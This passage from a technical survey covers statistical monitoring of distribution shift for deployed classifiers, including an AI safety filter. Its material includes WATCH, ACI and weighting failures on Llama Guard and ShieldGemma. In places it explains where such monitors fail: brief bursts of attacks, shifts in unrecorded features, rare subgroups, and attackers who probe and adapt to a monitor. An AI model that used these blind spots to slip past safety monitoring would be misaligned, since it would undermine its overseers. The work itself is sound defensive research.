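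In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object more broadly to comparing windows. In their example, the mean of a stream rises in steps from 0 to 10 standard deviations. Splitting the stream in the middle gives two halves whose means differ by only about 5, so the comparison understates the change from beginning to end. They conclude that an alarm shows a difference between two chosen samples, and that developers can seldom verify a real change because nobody has recorded when real changes happened. An improvement in the model's performance does not confirm a real change, since frequent alarms can improve a model simply by triggering retraining on recent data.

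### Changes that come too early or end too soon

A monitor cannot detect a change that occurred before the developers collected its reference data, because the reference already includes that change. Suppose they start monitoring a month after launch and use the first week of logs as the reference. If half of the prompts were already long by then, the monitor compares one 50/50 mix of long and short prompts with another and raises no alarm, even though the filter's error is now 11% instead of the 3.8% in its test report. Comparing the logs with the original test data would reveal the change.

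A brief change may end before it has produced enough evidence to detect it. Suppose the share of long prompts jumps to 50% for five prompts and then returns to 10%. Even if developers knew which five prompts to check, raising an alarm when at least three were long would detect the burst only half the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. In practice, they don't know which prompts to check, and later prompts provide no further evidence because they come from the old distribution. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe such "blip drift" as possibly undetectable in principle. This burst adds less than half a mistake on average, but five successful attacks in a row could do serious damage.

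Brief changes also explain why no test can detect every departure from a stable distribution. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a long series of coin flips in which only the first coin has a different bias. The paper states the result for exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent observations are exchangeable exactly when they all have the same distribution, so the example applies to stationarity too.

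If the first coin lands heads 60% of the time and all the others 50%, the change alters the probability of any event by at most 10 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects it at most 15% of the time, however many flips follow. If the first coin is even closer to the others, the test detects the change barely more often than it raises a false alarm. Some possible changes are arbitrarily small, so developers have to decide which ones their test should detect. Ramdas and colleagues choose to detect sequences in which each flip depends on the one before.

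They also prove that a betting score can never grow if it uses every flip and its expected value doesn't increase under any exchangeable sequence. Vovk explains that conformal test martingales avoid this problem because they use less information than the full sequence and add random numbers.

### Rare subgroups and unrecorded features

A large change within a small subgroup hardly affects overall statistics. Suppose one customer sends 0.1% of the filter's prompts, and the share of that customer's prompts that are long jumps from 10% to 50%. The overall share of long prompts rises only from 10% to 10.04%. Developers comparing two windows of traffic would need about 8.8 million prompts in each to detect that rise with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

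If the developers compared only this customer's prompts, they would need about 17 in each window, which arrive within about 17,000 prompts of total traffic. At a million prompts a day, the new window fills in about 25 minutes instead of almost nine days. In practice, ordinary daily variation would probably hide such a small change in overall traffic. But the developers must choose the subgroups in advance, and each additional monitor produces its own false alarms.

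If the monitor doesn't record the feature that changes, the proof for concept shift also applies. Suppose the monitor reads only a summary g(x), such as a prompt's length. If the distribution of g(X) stays the same, so does the probability of an alarm, whatever happens to the rest of the prompt. For example, if a tenth of the traffic switched to a language that the filter handles badly, but prompt lengths kept the same distribution, a length monitor would be no more likely to raise an alarm. The developers can fix this problem without labels by recording the language. If the missing information is outside the prompt, such as who wrote it, they need another source of data.

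### What labels buy and what they cost

Labels from deployment make concept shift detectable, because the monitor can compare the filter's outputs with them. But these labels are usually scarce, and detecting a small rise in the error rate takes many of them.

Priye and colleagues tested such a monitor on CLINC, the data set of user queries. They turned 2.5% of the outcomes from correct to incorrect without changing the queries. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a Bonferroni correction for the repeated tests. It detected the shift within 2,000 monitored queries in only 11.3% of runs.

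Developers can quickly run out of labels, as the filter's new policy shows. To detect the rise in overall error from 3.8% to 4.8% with 80% power, they would need about 6,400 labelled prompts from before the change and as many from after it. If they label 5% of the traffic, the filter will have processed about 130,000 prompts after the change by the time they have enough. At one minute per label, labelling the prompts from after the change would alone take more than 100 hours.

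If the developers suspect that the change affects long prompts, they can label only those. The error on long prompts rises from 20% to 30%, which takes about 290 labels on each side to detect. This is 22 times fewer labels, but the developers would miss a change that affected only short prompts.

Labels can also help to identify the type of shift. Prinster and colleagues run one monitor on labelled data and another on inputs alone. If only the first raises an alarm, they treat it as a sign of concept shift.

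### Separating covariate from concept shift with two classifiers

Comparing error rates cannot separate a change in the inputs from a change in P(Y|X) when both occur together. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proposes measuring each change. The method trains two classifiers, or discriminators, to distinguish source data from deployment data, using equal numbers of labelled examples from each. One discriminator receives only the input x, as in density-ratio estimation, and the other receives x and its label y.

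The score for each classifier is its cross-entropy on held-out examples, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct data set). Guessing 50% every time gives ln 2, or 0.693, and perfect knowledge gives 0. If Z denotes the data set an example came from, the method rests on an exact identity for mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

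I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

The first term on the right is the part of the difference that the inputs explain. It equals ln 2 minus the cross-entropy of the best possible input-only classifier. The second term is the part the label adds once the input is known. It equals the drop in cross-entropy when the classifier also receives the label.

Under pure covariate shift, this second term is zero, however large the shift, because a given input's label has the same distribution in both data sets. When the filter's mix moves from 90/10 to 50/50, the best input-only classifier, which uses length, has a cross-entropy of 0.591, and adding labels doesn't change it. Suppose instead that the mix stays the same but a new policy reverses the correct label for 4% of prompts. If each prompt has one definite correct label, the input-only classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.693, and adding labels reduces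 it by 0.04 × 0.693 = 0.028.

A reading of zero supports reweighting only if the source and deployment inputs overlap. If every deployment prompt is in a language absent from the source data, the input-only classifier identifies each example's origin perfectly, and adding the label cannot improve it. The reading is then zero even if the filter makes completely different errors on the new language. Oda therefore recommends deferring the decision when the source and deployment inputs are easy to tell apart.

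Imperfect classifiers also distort the estimate of concept shift. Oda proves that only weaknesses in the input-only classifier can inflate the estimate, and only weaknesses in the other classifier can reduce it. In one constructed case with no concept shift, a linear input-only classifier could not represent a change in the spread of the inputs, and the estimate was 0.024. With more flexible classifiers, it was −0.003.

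Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of data sets, drawn from artificial data, electricity records and Covertype, a data set of forest types. Within each of these three groups, the new method scored every pair with a concept shift above every pair with only a covariate shift. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did equally well, but it got worse when Oda increased the number of features to 64. With random forests as the classifiers and 6,000 labelled examples from each data set, the new method still separated the pairs perfectly at 128 features. With 1,000 examples from each, it was reliable only up to 64 features.

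In another test, Oda swapped the labels of two easily confused forest types in a region that contained 22% of the Covertype data, to imitate a change in labelling guidelines. The inputs stayed the same, so input monitors detected no change, while the new method's reading was nine standard errors above zero. The method also detected random corruption of 10% of the labels in a set of human-labelled images, but it did not detect differences between real groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones. The evidence is therefore strongest for large changes that Oda created deliberately.

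### Detectability by kind of change

| Kind of change | Data needed | What governs the delay | Is detection realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt change in recorded inputs | Unlabelled inputs | Size of the change and the required run length | Yes |
| Gradual drift in recorded inputs | Unlabelled inputs and a reference that does not drift with them | Speed of the drift and ordinary variation in traffic | Yes, once the drift exceeds that variation |
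| Recurring change | Unlabelled inputs | Window length compared with the cycle | Yes, unless the windows match the cycle |
| Label shift | Unlabelled inputs; labels to distinguish it from covariate shift | Change in class frequencies and accuracy of the classifier | The change, yes; its type, only with labels |
| Change in a rare subgroup | Inputs that identify the subgroup | Number of inputs from that subgroup | Yes, if developers monitor it separately |
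| Brief change | Unlabelled inputs | Evidence available before it ends | Only if it is large enough for its length |
| Change before the reference period | Older data, such as the original test set | Size of the older sample | Only by comparison with the older data |
| Change in an unrecorded feature | The missing feature | Size of the change once monitoring includes the feature | Not until developers record it |
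| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | Labels from deployment | Rise in error and rate of labelling | Not without labels; slow with few |
| Concept shift on inputs absent from the source data | Labels for the new inputs | Number of new labels | The new inputs, yes; a change in P(Y\|X), no, for lack of old labels to compare |

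## From an alarm to a correction

Developers learn from an alarm that something has changed, but not how to respond. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels a small random sample of recent inputs after signs of drift, and allows lightweight adaptation only if an upper bound on the current error rate is low enough. WATCH, a system by Prinster and colleagues, starts adapting as soon as the inputs change and then tests whether the adaptation works.

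### How WATCH adapts

WATCH runs two conformal test martingales side by side. The input monitor scores each new input by its distance to its nearest neighbour. The main monitor scores how badly the model's prediction fits the true outcome, so it needs a label for every case it reads. The procedure has four steps:

1. While the input monitor is quiet, the main monitor gives every calibration example the same weight.
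2. When the input monitor's evidence passes a threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration set and begins training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It updates the classifier after each new input and converts its output into density ratios.
3. The main monitor now computes a weighted p-value for each new case, which is the share of the calibration weight that belongs to examples with higher scores. As before, a random number breaks ties. The same weights adjust the model's prediction sets.
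4. The main monitor keeps betting against these p-values. If its wealth reaches a threshold such as 100, it raises an alarm, which means that the correction has failed.

Suppose the safety filter's mistakes receive the highest scores. The filter makes mistakes on 3.8% of prompts in the calibration data and on 11% after the move to 50% long prompts. Without weights, 11% of the new p-values fall below 0.038, and the gambler's wealth grows. With weights of 0.556 for short prompts and 5 for long ones, mistakes make up 11% of the calibration weight. Then 11% of the new p-values fall below 0.11, as expected by chance, so the gambler gains nothing.

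A correction could also maintain coverage by producing useless prediction sets that contain every label. WATCH is designed to lower the p-values of inputs with such sets, so a correction that often produces them triggers an alarm sooner.

### Harmless shifts, harmful shifts and delays

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a data set of 33,005 records with 107 features. They used a third of the records for training and a third for calibration, then streamed 3,000 of the rest. After the 500th record, they began to favour younger and better-educated patients, whose outcomes they expected to be easier to predict. They repeated the experiment with 200 random seeds.

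The shift was harmless, since the unweighted prediction intervals covered more than the intended 90% of outcomes after it, but an ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. It did similarly well on bicycle rental and superconductor data. The researchers created these shifts by sampling records with certain feature values more often after the change, so the new inputs still overlapped with the old ones.

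They then tested harsher changes by brightening images from CIFAR-10, averaging the results over five runs:

| Brightness change | Share of unaltered images | Ordinary martingale | WATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No alarm | No alarm |
| Level 1 | Over 50% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Level 3 | 40% | Not reported here | Evidence rises, but no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | Not reported here | Alarm |

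Across many types of image corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary martingale. However, it had an advantage in these tests because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into its validation data to improve the weights. A deployer would not have such images before the shift.

In a third set of experiments, the researchers introduced a concept shift by changing the outcomes for given inputs. They compared WATCH with a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly tracks how often prediction sets miss the true outcome. The table gives the average delays, measured in observations, first with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and then with an average run length of 20,000.

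| Data set | WATCH, 1% limit | Direct tracking, 1% limit | WATCH, run length | Direct tracking, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH's large advantage under the 1% limit mostly disappears under the run-length criterion. The weights are useful for preventing unnecessary alarms, but they aren't the source of this advantage, since an ordinary martingale took 115 observations on the medical data.

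### When inputs and P(Y|X) change together

Prinster and colleagues also use the two monitors to diagnose the cause of a shift. Their rule works when only one thing has changed, but each combination of alarms has other possible explanations:

| Input monitor | Main monitor | WATCH's diagnosis | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift, successfully corrected | Too few labels to detect a failure |
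| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct | Concept shift at the same time, or a poor density-ratio estimator |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Covariate shift that the input monitor missed |

Suppose the share of long prompts rises to 50%, and a new policy raises the filter's error on long prompts from 20% to 30%. The input monitor detects the change in length, and WATCH learns the correct weights. These weights imply an error of 11%, but the true error is 16%. Even a monitor given both error rates in advance would need about 400 labelled prompts to reach a wealth of 100. By the time the main monitor raises its alarm, the input monitor has also detected a change, so the rule attributes the alarm to an extreme covariate shift. The developers might then look for better weights, although the weights are already correct and the problem is that the filter still applies the old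 policy.

The researchers did not test this combination. Developers could identify the real cause by comparing the error on labelled long prompts before and after the change, or by using Oda's two classifiers, which measure the change in P(Y|X) separately.

The rule can also fail in the opposite direction. In an earlier example, a template for disguising requests grew from 0.1% to 5% of the traffic and raised the filter's error from 3.8% to 8%. The source data already contain a few such prompts, so each new one may have a close neighbour among them. The main monitor could then raise an alarm while the input monitor does not. WATCH would classify the change as a concept shift and not attempt the reweighting that would have worked.

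Whether the correction works also depends on the density-ratio estimator. In a simulated example, Prinster and colleagues used logistic regression to distinguish two sets of inputs that no straight line could separate. The correction failed and WATCH raised an alarm. When they used a neural network instead, WATCH corrected the same shift without an alarm. So a shift that looks "extreme" may just be too complex for the chosen estimator, or too recent for the estimator to have been trained on enough new inputs.

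### A condition added later

WATCH's limit on false alarms requires the weighted p-values to be independent. The first four versions of the paper stated that correct weights guarantee this independence for any sequence of data. The fifth version corrects that claim, after a review of the theory with help from the language model Claude Opus 5 revealed a gap.

The counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they agree, the third is another fair flip, but if they differ, the third repeats the second. Each p-value is uniform on its own, but the second p-value gives information about the third. A gambler who bets on the third p-value only when the second is below 0.5 gains 8.3% per bet on average, even with perfect weights. The wealth can therefore grow even when the correction has not failed.

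The missing condition is bag sufficiency, which means that the next observation may depend on which values have already occurred, but not on their order. Independent observations satisfy it, and the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests already assumes independence, so the correction does not affect the experiments. Real chatbot traffic may violate the condition because people often follow one long prompt with another.

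Freezing the calibration set creates another gap in the theory. Every later p-value depends on the same calibration scores, so the theorem applies directly only to the first case after adaptation starts. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing new calibration data for each case or assuming that the calibration set is large enough to represent the source scores exactly. With a finite frozen set, a long enough stream could cause an alarm just because the calibration sample was slightly unrepresentative.

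### When every weight hits its floor

Leong tried a similar sequence on the four safety classifiers from the earlier benchmark, first detecting a shift, then estimating density ratios, then adjusting the prediction sets. Leong estimated the ratios with logistic regression on each classifier's embeddings and kept the resulting weights between 0.1 and 10.

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated the old and new prompts perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of belonging to the new data, so all 300 weights fell to the floor of 0.1. The effective sample size was then

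(300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.1²) = 900 / 3 = 300.

No adaptation occurred for any of the three kinds of new prompts tested: public jailbreaks, paraphrased harmful requests and requests with adversarial suffixes. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300 in each case. That usually means weighting has not reduced precision, but here it reflected equal weights, which leave the mix of calibration prompts unchanged.

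The average weight of 0.1 would have revealed the problem, because correct density ratios average 1 over the source data. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this discrepancy, so developers should check the average before dividing, along with the share of weights at the floor or ceiling.

Part of the cause is the size of the embeddings, which contain 768 numbers per prompt for the two smaller classifiers and about 4,000 for the two larger ones. When an embedding has more numbers than there are prompts, a linear classifier can often separate two samples that come from the same distribution. Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by randomly splitting unshifted prompts into groups of 300 and 200. The regression assigned 94% of its training prompts to the correct group but did no better than chance on new ones. It put 30% of the weights at the floor and reduced the effective sample size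 to 147. DeBERTa's embeddings are the same size but did not cause this problem, so size alone does not explain it.

To fix the collapse, Leong used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the embeddings vary most. With 32 directions and the public jailbreaks as new prompts, Llama Guard's coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885, close to the target of 0.90. Its effective sample size fell from 300 to 19.6, so the new threshold depended on the equivalent of about 20 calibration prompts. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 directions, and both models' weights collapsed with 128. Leong did not measure whether PCA restores coverage on the other two kinds of prompts.

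ShieldGemma's coverage was 0.690 without weights, 0.765 with the collapsed weights, and 0.895 with 32 PCA directions, so PCA accounts for only the gain from 0.765 to 0.895. The gain with the collapsed weights came at least partly from an implementation detail, because the new prompt always had a weight of 1 while the calibration prompts had a total weight of only 30. The threshold therefore had to cover 0.9 × 31 = 27.9 units of weight, or 93% of the calibration prompts instead of about 90%.

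The coverage results are also seriously confounded because every calibration prompt was harmless and every new prompt was harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how well a classifier scores harmful ones. The higher coverage may have come from a looser threshold that put both labels in more prediction sets, in which case the system would have sent those prompts to a person. Leong did not measure the set sizes. The collapse does not depend on the labels, because the regression uses only embeddings.

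### The cost of testing first

WATCH and Leong's system correct for shift only after an alarm. Statisticians call this a preliminary-test estimator, because the result of a test determines which estimate to use. It works well if nothing has changed or if the change is large, but it can do badly when the change is moderate.

Suppose the filter's developers test for a shift by comparing 200 source prompts with 200 deployment prompts at the 5% significance level. If the test raises an alarm, they use the new share of long prompts to correct their error estimate. Otherwise, they report the old estimate of 3.8%. If the share of long prompts rises from 10% to 15%, the true error becomes 4.7%, but the test detects the rise only about a third of the time.

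The table compares this approach with never correcting and with always correcting. It assumes that the developers know the filter's exact error rates on short and long prompts. The last three columns give the typical (root mean square) distance between the estimated and true error, in percentage points.

| Long prompts in deployment | True error | Chance of an alarm | Never correct | Always correct | Correct only after an alarm |
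|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 5% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 12% | 4.2% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 4.7% | 33% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 81% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 7.4% | Over 99% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Compared with always correcting, testing first halves the typical mistake when nothing has changed, because it usually avoids adding noise from the deployment sample. But when the share is 15% or 20%, testing first almost doubles the typical mistake. Larger windows have the same weakness, but at smaller changes, which matter less.

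Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the preliminary test. When the test raises no alarm, a large source sample gives a narrow interval around 3.8%. If the true error is 4.7%, the test raises no alarm two thirds of the time, and the interval then misses the true error. An interval that developers describe as 95% reliable would therefore contain the true error at most a third of the time.

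### Using the same data to trigger and fit a correction

The estimate is also biased after a correct alarm. When the true share of long prompts is 15%, a window of 200 prompts is more likely to trigger an alarm if it contains unusually many long ones. The average share in windows that trigger an alarm is 17.1%, which gives an estimated error of 5.1% instead of 4.7%. When there is no alarm, the estimate is 3.8%. The average over all windows is 4.2%, so the two biases do not cancel.

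False alarms have the same effect. Suppose the true share of long prompts is still 10%, but an alarm occurs because the new window happens to contain too many of them. The share in such windows averages 13.5%. The developers then raise their estimate of the filter's error to 4.4%, although the true error is still 3.8%.

Stream monitors can produce even larger biases because they stop when recent data look most unusual. Seven long prompts in a row were enough to trigger the CUSUM monitor described earlier. If the developers used only those seven as their target sample, they would estimate that all prompts are long and that the filter's error is 20%.

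They can remove this bias by using one set of prompts to trigger the correction and later prompts to fit it. If the true share is 15%, a fresh window gives an average estimate of 4.7%, whatever the first window contained. Waiting for later prompts delays the correction and does not help with shifts that the test missed. WATCH similarly treats inputs as target data only after the input monitor raises an alarm.

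Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, develops a test of whether a correction works, which compares the corrected model's predictions with the original model's on newly labelled cases. The test's guarantee holds only if the user chooses the correction before seeing those cases. The user can choose it using data from a pilot study, but can't then test it on the same data. A positive result means only that the corrected model predicts better than the original, not that the correction is the right size.

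### Why silence is not evidence of stability

A monitor may fail to raise an alarm because it has too little data. In the 200-prompt comparison, it raises an alarm only 10% of the time when the share of long prompts rises to 12%, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. The absence of an alarm therefore does little to distinguish between the two cases.

Choi gives another example, using a test of whether traffic has moved beyond an acceptable range. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the range allowed the mean to move by up to 0.6 standard deviations. When the mean moved by 1 standard deviation, the test raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams, typically after 37 inputs. When it moved by 0.7, just outside the range, the test raised an alarm within 300 inputs only 13.4% of the time.

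To show that traffic is stable, developers need an equivalence test. Unlike an ordinary test for change, it starts from the null hypothesis that the change is at least as large as some tolerance, and developers need enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points around 10%, they run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether they can rule out a share of 8% or less and a share of 12% or more. If they can rule out both, they can conclude that the share is within 2 points of 10%. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 8% and 12%.

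If the share is still exactly 10%, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of confirmation is about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 1,900.

A window of 200 prompts is too small to confirm stability at this tolerance. Even if exactly 20 of them were long, the 90% interval would run from 6.5% to 13.5%. A true share of 11% is still within the tolerance, but confirming this takes about 6,000 prompts because 11% is closer to the limit.

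The tolerance should depend on how much harm the developers can accept. A 2-point rise in long prompts increases the filter's error by only 0.36 points. If a 1-point increase in error is acceptable, the tolerance becomes 5.6 points and the test needs only about 250 prompts.

### Confirming covariate balance

These sample sizes assume a single test, with the number of samples fixed in advance. Developers who repeat the test after every prompt and stop at the first success will confirm false claims too often. Choi's method allows continuous checking without this problem, and it can also evaluate a proposed correction.

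Before monitoring starts, the developers fix the weights w and choose balancing functions f_1, …, f_m. A balancing function might record whether a prompt is long, whether it contains code or which language it uses. For each function, they set a tolerance ε_j. The weights imply a corrected average of each function:

μ_w,j = E_source[w(X) · f_j(X)] / E_source[w(X)].

The developers then compute a confidence sequence for each function's true average in the deployment data. With a given probability, the sequence's intervals cover the true average at every sample size simultaneously, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee at only one sample size. The developers confirm the correction as soon as all m intervals lie within their tolerances of the corrected averages.

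If the correction is outside its tolerance for at least one function, the probability of ever confirming it is at most δ, the error rate of the confidence sequences. An interval that contains an average outside the tolerance cannot fit inside the tolerance. A false confirmation therefore requires at least one confidence sequence to miss its true average at some point, which happens with probability at most δ.

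For functions with values between 0 and 1, Choi gives a simple confidence sequence that extends the following distance on either side of the observed average after n inputs:

√( ln(2mπ²n² / (6δ)) / (2n) ).

With one function, a tolerance of 2 points and δ = 5%, the filter's developers would need at least 31,000 prompts, about 16 times as many as the fixed-sample test requires. The formula has to allow for continuous checking and assumes the largest possible variance. Methods that adapt to the observed variance can need fewer prompts. A filter that reads a million prompts a day would receive 31,000 in about 45 minutes.

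The source sample can also be too small to confirm a correction. The corrected average is estimated from that sample, so the developers have to show that the deployment average is close to every plausible value of it. With 1,000 source prompts, the weights of 0.556 and 5 imply a 50% share of long prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 10 points wide, so no deployment average can be within 2 points of both ends. The developers would need at least 6,700 source prompts to be able to confirm the correction. With fewer, the check fails whether or not the correction is good.

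If the uncertainty in the source average has its own error rate η, the probability of a false confirmation is at most δ + η. Widening the tolerance to allow for this uncertainty is a mistake. In Choi's simulation of a correction that was outside its tolerance, doing so falsely confirmed the correction in 37.6% of 4,000 runs, while the valid method never confirmed it.

### The choice of balancing functions

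A confirmation applies only to the chosen balancing functions. In Choi's simulation, inputs had 20 features, and the correction matched the target averages of only the first five. When the balancing functions covered just those five, the method confirmed the correction in all 500 runs, typically after 632 inputs. When they covered all 20, the method never confirmed it within 1,200 inputs.

The filter has the same problem if its developers check only length. In the essay-and-code example, weights based on length give the correct share of long prompts, one half, so they pass the check. But they don't account for the shift from essays to code, and the estimated error is 11% while the true error is 18.5%. Adding a balancing function for code would reveal the mistake.

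The most useful function for the developers would be r(x), the filter's expected error on each prompt. Under covariate shift, the average of r(x) in deployment is the true error, and its corrected average is the weighted estimate. If these two averages are within 1 point of each other, the estimate is within 1 point of the true error. However, the developers have to estimate r(x) from source labels, which could introduce another error. For conformal prediction, the corresponding function is the probability that an input's true label has a score below the threshold.

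Choi also describes a monitor that needs no balancing functions. It multiplies together the weights of successive deployment inputs, and the product tends to grow if the correction makes the source data more like the deployment data. The monitor can reveal a correction in the wrong direction, but not one that is too small.

The weights from the window that straddled the change, 0.778 for short prompts and 3 for long ones, show the difference. They gave an estimated error of 7.4% instead of 11%. On traffic with equal numbers of short and long prompts, the logarithm of the running product of the prompts' weights grows by about 0.42 per prompt, so the product would typically reach 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, after about seven prompts. Balance confirmation would almost certainly reject the same weights, because they imply that 30% of prompts are long when the true share is 50%.

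A correction that is too small can leave most of the coverage loss in place. Choi simulated a shift that reduced the coverage of 90% prediction intervals to 81.4%. Weights for a shift half as large raised coverage only to 83.8%, while the exact weights restored it to 90.2%. The exact weights made the intervals 59% wider on average. When Choi also used them to retrain the model, the intervals were only 3% wider than the original ones and coverage was 90.3%.

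Balance confirmation uses no labels from deployment, so it cannot test whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

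## Correcting without waiting for an alarm

A correction that depends on an alarm can't start until the alarm comes, and a slow shift can do a lot of harm before then. In an earlier example, the share of long prompts rose by 0.1 percentage points a day, but ordinary daily variation delayed the alarm by 16 days. At a million prompts a day, the safety filter would make about 23,000 extra mistakes in that time, even though its error rate would be only 0.3 percentage points higher at the end.

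Small shifts are also hard to detect, but they can still break a guarantee. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, reweighted the test inputs of nine regression data sets along the direction in which they varied most. Even when the shift was small, conformal intervals meant to cover 95% of outcomes often covered fewer, sometimes far fewer.

For moderate shifts, correcting every time also roughly halved the filter's typical estimation error compared with testing first. In *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that an earlier change detector compares current inputs with the original ones but does not specify how to update the model.

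### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts prediction sets according to their own mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target error α with a working level α_t and update it after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next threshold is the calibration score at quantile 1 − α_t, so a lower α_t gives larger sets.

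Suppose the target error is 10%, the step size is 0.01 and the working level starts at 0.1. A miss lowers the level by 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, to 0.091, which moves the threshold from the 90th percentile to the 90.9th. A hit raises the level by 0.001, to 0.101. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level holds steady only if the sets miss one label in ten.

After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most

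(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

With these settings the limit is 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, so it also covers concept shift. It holds because the level can't move more than one step outside the range from 0 to 1. The level rises whenever it is below 0, because the set then contains every label and cannot miss, and it falls whenever it is above 1, because the set is then empty and always misses.

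The update rule also determines how many extra misses occur during an adjustment. Suppose the filter's traffic moves to 50% long prompts, and the working level must fall to 0.02 for the sets to miss 10% of labels. A fall of 0.08 requires 0.08/0.01 = 8 misses beyond the one in ten that the target allows. If the traffic changes suddenly and the miss rate jumps to 26%, the adjustment takes at least 50 prompts on average. If the same change is spread over 10,000 prompts, there are still about eight extra misses, and the average miss rate is 10.08%. With an alarm-based correction, slower drift causes more mistakes in total.

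Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on stock-market volatility with a step size of 0.005. Its coverage over windows of about two years varied no more than chance would explain. A fixed level failed clearly on four of the 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed level lost coverage whenever the time zone changed, while ACI stayed near 90%. In the volatility test, however, ACI's coverage swung much more widely when the score did not divide the errors by the predicted volatility.

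The long-run guarantee concerns only average coverage. A method that returned every label 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10% would also satisfy it. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, warn that a period of severe undercoverage after a shift can go unnoticed in a long average. For example, 1,000 prompts at 70% coverage would lower the average over 100,000 prompts by only 0.2 points.

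### The price of adapting when nothing has changed

ACI keeps moving its threshold even when the data are stable. With a step size of 0.01, its coverage typically varies by about 2 points around 90%. A step size of 0.001 reduces this to 0.7 points, but the filter's jump would then cause 80 extra misses instead of eight. Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the coverage error at a single step. The step size that minimises this bound grows with the square root of the speed of drift, which developers rarely know. The bound also assumes that the calibration scores stay fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) criticises this assumption because developers should recalibrate on recent data when the distribution shifts.

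Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show how much of this instability is avoidable. They consider guarantees that keep the observed miss rate within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. ACI with a constant step size achieves β = 1, which holds the miss rate closer to the target than a perfect method would. Over 10,000 independent cases, the observed coverage of sets with exactly 90% coverage typically varies by 0.3 percentage points by chance. To keep it closer to 90%, a method has to enlarge its sets after unlucky runs and shrink them after lucky ones, even though the sets already had the right coverage.

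Gui and colleagues prove that, in stable conditions, a method with a guarantee of β up to 1/2 can accumulate coverage errors no faster than ordinary conformal prediction. Their method uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when necessary to keep the miss rate within its limit. A stricter guarantee always makes errors accumulate faster in stable conditions. With ACI with shrinking steps, they accumulate faster than necessary for any β between 0 and 1.

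### Late and missing labels

ACI needs each label before it makes the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt analyse a version in which labels arrive τ steps late. This version splits the stream into τ interleaved sequences, each with its own working level, and the limit on the long-run error becomes τ times as large. If every label arrives a day late and the filter processes a million prompts a day, the limit stays above 100% for the first 91 days.

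A single working level can overshoot instead. Suppose 100 labels arrive together after the filter's jump, and 26 of them are misses. Updating once per label would lower the level from 0.1 to −0.06, so the next prediction sets would contain every possible label. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this risk and averages the updates from labels that arrive together.

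Labels may also never arrive. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, give the example of a safety monitor that either processes an input with a probe that takes little compute or escalates it to a person or a stronger model. Only escalated inputs receive labels. Their method escalates a random fraction T^(−1/3) of T inputs, which is 1% of a million prompts, or 10,000. It then uses the labels from those inputs to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have performed.

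Expected coverage is at least a level chosen by the user, minus a term that shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the number of prompts. With 101 candidate thresholds and a million prompts, the bound puts this term at 5.3 points, so a user who wants at least 90% coverage would set the level to 95.3%. The calculation counts escalated prompts as misses. The guarantee holds however the inputs shift, as long as they don't react to the method's choices. An attacker who probes the monitor and adapts would break that condition.

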